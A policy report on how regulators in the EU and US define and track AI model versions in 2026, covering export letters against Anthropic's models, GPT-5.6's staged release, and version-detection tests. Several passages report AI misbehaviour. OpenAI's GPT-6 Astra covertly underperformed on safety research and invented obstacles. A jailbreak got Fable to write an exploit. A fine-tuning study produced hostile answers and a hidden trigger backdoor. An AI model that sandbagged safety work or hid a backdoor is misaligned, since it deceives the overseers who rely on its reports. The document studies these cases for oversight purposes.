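The European Commission's lifecycle rule is the counterpart to China's vague "important update". It treats everything a developer does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers merge weights, compress models and train one model on another's output, which makes it hard to draw the line anywhere else.

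Under this rule Larch version 2 needs no new notice, however much further training it received. Even if the company used more computing on versions 2 to 10 than on the original run, all ten would still be one model. A new pre-training run would produce a new model that needs its own notice, even if the company sold it as "Larch 11" and customers saw it as a routine update.

The Commission deals with changes to a model through continuous duties on its developer. Developers must keep their documentation up to date and assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. Most of the developers concerned have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this. Those that have not can expect more questions from the AI Office, including about changes to their models. This approach avoids the delays of a permission list,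 but it does not require anyone outside the company to examine a new version before its public release.

Another company that modifies Larch becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train Larch. If Larch's training took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. The new model also counts as having systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission. Much of the paperwork covers only the modification, so the second company does not have to document Larch's original training.

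Often the second company will not know how much computing went into the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that modifies Larch with 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore stay below the limit if it knew or could estimate the original figure, but exceed it if it could not. Developers that keep their training figures secret can thus make it harder for companies that modify their models to stay below the limit.

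The guidelines also leave some doubt about who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes Larch through the developer's API, the developer still holds the weights, and the Commission suggests that control of them may be an important factor in deciding who made the change. If the change is attributed to the developer, the result is still Larch, however much computing the fine-tuning used.

The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the one-third mark at present and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". For AI systems in high-risk uses, the Act's rule on changes depends on their effects. A "substantial modification" is a change that was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A small amount of training that removed a model's safeguards could meet a test like that. The advantage of the compute test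 is that a company can apply it before starting work.

### GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol

An audit published on 7 August 2026 shows how hard the lifecycle rule is for outsiders to check. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 published summaries and another 20 that the group believed were missing. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

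This may be legal. If Sol and Luna come from the same pre-training run, the Commission counts them as one model, and one summary could cover both. If OpenAI trained Sol separately, Sol needs its own summary. The AI Accountability Lab could not tell which was true, and the names are not enough to decide it. The group plans to treat such cases as separate models because it considers both models to be at the frontier and to pose systemic risks. That is stricter than the lifecycle rule, under which two advanced models can still count as one.

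It is also possible that the group missed an existing summary for Sol. The auditors complained that the documents were very hard to find and that they had discovered several by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

Other developers differ on whether one summary should cover several models. Google published one document for a whole family, although the auditors saw significant differences between the models and in how Google had trained them. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models of the same family, and these often differed in important ways, including the date each model went on the market. Readers can learn more about a particular model's training data from separate summaries, even where the law might have allowed a single one.

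The missing document concerns training data and is also required for models without systemic risk. But the Commission's list of models with systemic risk uses the same definition of a model, so an entry for "GPT-5.6" would leave readers with the same question about Luna and Sol. The Commission could answer it by naming in each entry all the products that come from the same pre-training run. Developers know which products these are, and customers could then look up the name they see on the screen.

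## Case report: United States controls on named AI models in 2026

The United States has no public register of AI models like China's. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models by name, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 18 days. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to selected customers first. Most public information about the government's side comes from unnamed officials and from letters that reporters saw and quoted.

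### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and withheld it from wide release. The announcement prompted work on an executive order about AI and cybersecurity. President Trump called off a first signing in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

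Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

Developers can volunteer for a review. They may ask whether a model still under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. The public launch may come some weeks after this limited release.

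A model is covered only once the NSA director decides that it is, but the order attaches no duties to that decision. The order does direct agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It doesn't define "model", and it has no rule on new versions, no procedure for removing a model and no requirement to publish the names of covered models.

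Section 3 of the order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and nobody can enforce the order in court. Agencies kept whatever powers they had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Three days on the market

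Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government had helped test Fable before the launch and approved its release.

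Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or any foreign person. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

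Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as a "deemed export". The letter therefore also covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An official told Axios, in *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that it wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The need to harden those systems is a reasonable argument for delay even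 if the first jailbreak was minor, because patched systems would be safer against a worse one.

Officials may also have been reacting to a more dramatic claim, which spread on 11 June, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an exercise. *The Once and Future Fable #4* attributes this claim to a series of misunderstandings, which some people in the government shared, but still describes the real result as a big deal.

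Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic later ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

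These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not reached the abilities that set Mythos apart. But they come from the company with the most to gain from the result, and they can't rule out that a better jailbreak would have gone further. The government never published its own comparison, so outsiders cannot tell why a weakness shared by several models justified restricting only Anthropic's.

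The shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them for cyber defence. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter of protest, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred executives. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find their own vulnerabilities before attackers caught up, and that the restriction gave them less time to do so.

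### What the letters named

The 12 June letter was about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its main sentence has no version number. Read literally, "the Mythos or Fable models" covers every version with either name, including the earlier Mythos Preview and later releases such as Fable 5.1. It would not cover the same weights under another name, or a rival's model with the same abilities. The letters to Nvidia had avoided part of this problem by describing the performance of future chips. Commerce withdrew its requirement before Fable 5.1 came out, so nobody had to decide which models the wording covered.

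On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It exempted "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", this time with a version number, for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown describes the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The annex was in effect a list of permitted customers for a product on a duty list. Lutnick could change the annex at any time, and the remaining restrictions stayed in force "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

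Mythos came back before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the government cared most about who used the models, since it had approved the organisations in the annex, while anyone could subscribe to Fable.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The model that returned on 1 July was therefore a different version from the one withdrawn, though both were called Fable 5.

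The third letter, of 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both products. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the decision on a new assessment of the risk and on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on release protocols. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the protocols also cover future models. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. The restriction on two products was thus replaced by conditions on how the company behaves, which are closer to a developer licence.

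| Letter | Products named | Effect | Wording reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | "the Mythos or Fable models" | Licence needed for any foreign person; Anthropic switches both off for everyone | Bloomberg |
| 26 June | "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" | No licence needed for organisations in the annex or for Anthropic's foreign staff | Axios |
| 30 June | "the Mythos or Fable models" | No licence needed, subject to Anthropic's promises | Baran |

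### Legal grounds and the lawsuit

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which provides for is-informed letters about military intelligence. Commerce sends is-informed letters about chips fairly regularly, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) points out, but it had never sent one this broad.

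Lawyers mainly object that remote access is not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security does not count potential access as a release, and that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. Separately, Mayer Brown objects that the statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that Lutnick did not identify any item for which the models were necessary.

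The worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with the military intelligence provision, which concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce had no existing list entry to apply, because the administration had abandoned the rule on model weights. Drafting a temporary 0Y521 entry would have taken longer than drafting a letter.

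Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. For cars and drugs, published law specifies what is needed to lift a restriction and who decides.

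Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order and signalling that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Because ordinary court review was mostly unavailable, this may have been the company's best legal argument.

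A week after Legion sued, Commerce dropped the licence requirement, leaving little for a judge to vacate. American courts sometimes still hear such a case if the government could easily do the same thing again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to do so. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the legal questions will remain unresolved for any future letter.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had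 "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software while producing about a third as much output. In other tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

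The preview began on 26 June and also included Terra, a mid-priced model, and Luna, a cheap and fast one. In OpenAI's naming system, the number is the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are lasting tiers that can advance on separate schedules. A list entry for "GPT-5.6" would therefore cover the cheapest model as well as the strongest. An entry for "Sol" would cover later generations of Sol but no Luna model, even if a future Luna became better at hacking than the Sol model that had worried officials.

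CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

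The official was right about the law, since no order required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI knew that Lutnick wanted the relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it would not pause. Fear of a similar letter probably does not fully explain OpenAI's decision, because the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*, but did not object to the testing.

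### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three sources said that it had no plans to publish the document and would give details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether a participating developer could still share a model with foreign governments. The question about sharing has practical consequences because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

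There is a good case for keeping the test secret. A hacking test may contain vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. The case is weaker for the names of covered models or the rules for choosing trusted partners, which the Cato Institute (2026) says will also stay hidden. Trusted partners can use a model weeks or months before their competitors, so a company that isn't chosen has an interest in knowing why.

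Small developers also complain that a company that was not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join the framework without knowing its terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to mirror the tests already under way, so it would have held few surprises for the largest companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics warn Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

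Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports of AI model test results while agencies carry out the executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics with quite different politics have called the result a licensing system. On the day GPT-5.6 went to its first customers, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an approval regime that was voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the charge most fully. It argues that the export letter, the limited preview and the secret framework together let the president decide, without a law from Congress, what standards a model must meet, who gets it early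 and when the public can have it.

The Center for American Progress says an administration could abuse these controls, for example by giving one political party early access to a model and refusing the other, or by holding back a company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened. Its distrust comes partly from an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist.

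The administration says that developers join the reviews voluntarily and that the June letter addressed a specific security risk. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and transparent law. The two sides therefore disagree more about how officials should stop a model than about whether they ever should.

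A separate essay in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop mandatory licensing that had no plausible basis in statute. This may be too optimistic when the government uses informal pressure instead. OpenAI agreed to its delay, so there was no order to challenge.

The voluntary reviews also have security weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target for attackers.

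### Bills in Congress and the accord on auditors

Several bills would give parts of these controls a statutory basis. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access, which would answer one of the objections to the June letter. The Congressional Research Service also mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that includes security tests for frontier models. The Center for American Progress calls the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts at rules for the most capable models.

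Representative Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would define the models it covers by their capabilities. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls this tricky but, in theory, great. A capability test would have avoided the arguments over names in the June letters, but someone would have to measure each new version. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

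The administration has also sought commitments from AI companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

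The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing that deadline. IT之家 reported that by the end of January the companies are also to adopt standards for their internal controls and set up independent boards to review whether they are keeping to the accord.

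Officials and companies have still not fully defined the "key areas" that the internal controls are meant to monitor, so an auditor hired in December could start work before knowing what to check. Like a developer licence, the accord covers new versions automatically but provides no evidence about any particular version.

### How much one episode can prove

The Anthropic and OpenAI cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what an approval list does. Fable was already on sale when the government acted, while GPT-5.6 was not. Amazon had reported a jailbreak of Fable but is not known to have reported one of GPT-5.6. Anthropic was also in a public fight with the administration. Any of these differences could explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request. Nobody can count the attacks that the 18-day restriction prevented, or the vulnerabilities that defenders would have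 found with Mythos in that time.

The episode is better evidence of what is possible in practice, because one example can be enough to show that. Officials restricted a named model on the same day they contacted its developer, and a rule about foreigners made the model unavailable to everyone because the developer could not tell which users were foreigners. Officials also settled both cases quickly, with GPT-5.6 going from preview to public launch in 13 days and Fable from restriction to release in 18, both well within the six weeks between versions of the imaginary Larch.

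Moving that quickly took an unusual amount of attention. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the talks with Anthropic as intense and daily, and a cabinet secretary signed the letters himself. An agency could hardly give that much attention to every new version from every leading developer.

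## Measurements of how AI models change between versions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together released 44 named general-purpose models between 5 February and 18 November 2026. An agency listing each version separately would have had to write more than one entry a week for these three companies alone. Developers also changed models between releases without renaming them.

### Release intervals in 2026

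Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), OpenAI's API changelog and Google's equivalent page (2026). The mid-November dates for OpenAI and Google come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) and *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copy official notes. The table leaves out specialised models, such as those for images, voice, coding or biology, and Google's open-weight Gemma line. A preview that later went on general release counts once. Anthropic's column ends on 9 November.

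| 2026 | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (GPT) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5: Opus 4.6; 17: Sonnet 4.6 | | 19: 3.1 Pro Preview |
| March | | 3: 5.3 Instant; 5: 5.4, 5.4 Pro; 17: 5.4 mini, 5.4 nano | 3: 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview |
| April | 7: Mythos Preview; 16: Opus 4.7 | 24: 5.5, 5.5 Pro | |
| May | 28: Opus 4.8 | | 19: 3.5 Flash |
| June | 9: Fable 5, Mythos 5; 30: Sonnet 5 | | |
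| July | 24: Opus 5 | 9: 5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | 21: 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| August | | | 13: 3.7 Flash |
| September | 1: Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1; 22: Opus 5.5; 28: Sonnet 5.5 | 3: 6 Astra; 22: 6 Sol, 6 Luna; 29: 6.1 Sol | 2: 3.8 Flash |
| October | 7: Haiku 5.5 | 26: 6.1 Terra | 13: 4 Argon |
| November | 9: Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 17: 6.2 Astra, 6.2 Sol | 10: 4 Carbon; 12: 4 Hydrogen; 18: 4 Neon |
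| Median interval | 21 days | 22 days | 23 days |

A customer who uses one product line sees new versions less often. Claude Opus went from 4.6 to 5.5 in four updates, with gaps of 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. Gemini Flash's gaps shortened from 63 days to 23 and then 20. Eleven lines in the table had at least two versions, counting GPT-5.4 to 5.5 and their Pro editions but excluding Mythos, which has shared Fable's release dates since June. The median of their 20 gaps is 66 days, and the shortest is a week, between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The imaginary Larch's six-week cycle is therefore somewhat fast for one product line but slow for a whole company.

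Since October, Anthropic's API has included a field for each model's product line, so software can group Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 without guessing from their names. This would help an authority whose approval list has entries for product lines. It would not show which models belong to the same family, because the field does not indicate whether two models come from the same pre-training run.

Companies also phase out old versions at very different speeds. Anthropic switched off Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its launch, while Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days.

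### Changes that kept the product name

OpenAI updated at least five chat models in 2026 without renaming them. Its notes for ChatGPT list new versions of GPT-5.2 Instant in February, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. The notes describe changes in style, such as fewer teasing phrases at the end of an answer, but give no test scores. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update to make that model more reliable with facts. The same day, the company pointed its "chat-latest" name to the newest ChatGPT model and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for production use in the API. This suggests that ChatGPT and the API had different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

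The fifth update, on 29 October, varied by plan. According to Releasebot, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its Free and Go plans and for those who had not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, the main GPT-6 model did not change, but the model that replaces it when a subscriber reaches the message limit did, so a Plus subscriber could get both the old and the new behaviour on the same day.

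Some changes were bug fixes. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations. A regulator that had tested the models on images in those three days would also have had to rerun its tests. OpenAI fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 eight days after that model's launch.

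Other changes don't alter the weights. In February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API and said the weights were the same. On 3 November Anthropic said that text from three existing models, including Claude Mythos 5, now carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps software recognise the text as Claude's.

Google often keeps an old model name working by sending its requests to a newer model. Since 8 October, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to 3.8 Flash. Since 1 December, so have requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to a different generation and product line. Releasebot reports that from 15 December, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, which can think for longer on complex tasks and so can cost more and respond more slowly. Anthropic's API returns an error when a program requests a retired model. That design is safer for a permission list because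 a product built on a listed model stops working instead of running on an unlisted one, though a hospital that depends on the product might prefer Google's approach.

### How much behaviour changed

A version number is a poor guide to the size of a change. The Chinese developer Moonshot numbered its October release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, like a modest update, but the model scored 81% on a hacking test, against 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. Without that filtering the model scored 90.5%, so the filtering reduced the gain by about a sixth. An authority that applied the predecessor's rating to the new version would have badly underestimated its hacking ability, even though Moonshot had tried to limit it.

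OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. 9to5Mac quoted the company as calling Astra a "significant jump in cyber capabilities" that met the Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. All of this information was available to regulators at launch.

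Two months later, OpenAI reported another difference in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks described as either capabilities research or safety research. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description. GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

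An average score across the two kinds of task would have hidden this gap. Results from GPT-5.6 Sol would have been misleading, because they would have suggested that there was nothing to look for. An authority that assessed each version separately would have had only 13 days to act after OpenAI published the finding before the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out.

Tests written for earlier models can also miss whole kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on one task for a long time. While only staff were using it, on a limited basis, it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. A reviewer using the old tests would probably have passed the model.

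### Small modifications

A developer can change a model's behavior a great deal with very little further training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for teaching.

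Training on 6,000 examples takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model, far below the one-third threshold at which European guidelines treat a modified model as new. The researchers also made a version that misbehaved only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, so a reviewer who didn't know the trigger would have seen a normal model.

Compression usually changes a model much less. Companies compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Kurtic, Marques, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The models lost essentially no accuracy in one 8-bit format and 1% to 3% in another. But individual answers can change even when the average score doesn't. If, out of a hundred questions, compression makes a model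 get three wrong that it used to get right and three right that it used to get wrong, the score stays the same but six answers differ. Such changes could matter in a model that advises on drug doses.

Access to tools can change a model's performance more than a new version does. OpenAI reported at the launch of o4-mini in April 2025 that the model solved 92.7% of the problems in that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 99.5% with a tool for running Python programs, making less than a tenth as many errors with the same weights. OpenAI often updates a model and its tools together. It released GPT-6 Astra alongside faster software for operating a computer in Codex, its coding agent, and reported that tasks on the Mind2Web test then took about half as long as with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure does not separate the model's contribution from the software's, and a list entry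 for the model alone would cover only part of the improvement.

There is less evidence on system prompts. On 22 January, OpenAI used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it updated the model itself to be more measured in tone. OpenAI's notes include no measurements of either change. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 on its consumer site, the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, which suggests that system prompts can affect safety as well as style.

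### Testing which version a service runs

An inspector who has a model's weights can easily identify the model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the chance that two different files have the same fingerprint by accident is about one in 10^77. False alarms are more likely, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the fingerprint.

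A developer could send the regulator the right fingerprint but run something else, so someone would have to check the servers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so a fingerprint of the weights would be the same for both. An entry would therefore need separate fingerprints for the system prompt, the settings and the classifiers.

Without the files, an outsider can only compare answers. A regulator could ask a model a secret set of questions during the review, store the answers and later ask the public service the same questions. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the regulator has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Suppose it accepts false alarms in 5% of tests and wants to catch 80% of real changes. If the reviewed version answers 90% of the questions correctly and the new one 88%, the regulator needs about 3,800 answers from each version.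 Detecting a gap as large as the one OpenAI found in Astra, 16% against 10%, takes about 490 graded items under each description. Both figures assume that the answers are independent.

Comparing the wording of answers takes fewer samples than comparing scores. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the statistical distance between two collections of text. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77% across the alterations they tried. They also tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced text that did not match the output of Meta's published weights. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would produce one or two mismatches. The test cannot show whether a provider had compressed the model, changed a setting or made a mistake.

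The researchers could run the published weights for comparison. For a closed model, the regulator would need answers recorded at the time of review or a reference copy that the developer keeps available. A regulator with neither can still compare the service's answers from week to week, which may reveal that something changed but not which version is running.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A regulator that tests one unchanged service every week with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test reduces that chance to about 5%, but the regulator must then collect more answers per test to catch the same changes.

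Changes that affect only some requests are much harder to find. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described server faults that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of them in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users reported. If only 16% of answers come from an altered source, the average difference shrinks to 16% of its full size, and a test needs roughly 39 times as many answers to find it (1/0.16²). A fingerprint would not have revealed the fault, because the weights were correct.

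Test results also depend on which account the tester uses. A tester with a Plus subscription would have found no change in the main GPT-6 model on 29 October, while people on the Free plan already had the new one. A developer that recognised the regulator's account could also send the regulator's questions to the listed version and everyone else's to another. The regulator would therefore need ordinary accounts on several plans.

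### What a version number hides

No single test catches every change that developers made in 2026 under an unchanged product name.

| Change under the same name | Example from 2026 | Fingerprint of the weights | Comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated model | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | Almost certainly changes | Probably finds it, given enough answers |
| New system prompt | GPT-5.2 Instant, January | Same | Finds it only if the tester uses the app |
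| Less thinking time | GPT-5.2 Thinking, January | Same | Most likely to find it on hard questions |
| Repair to image handling | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September | Depends on where the bug was | Finds it only with image questions |
| Old name sent to a new model | Gemini 3.7 Flash, October | Changes | Probably finds it |
| Update for some plans only | GPT-6, October | Probably changes for those plans | Finds it only from an affected account |
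| Watermark | Claude Mythos 5, November | Same | May raise an alarm although the model's abilities are the same |

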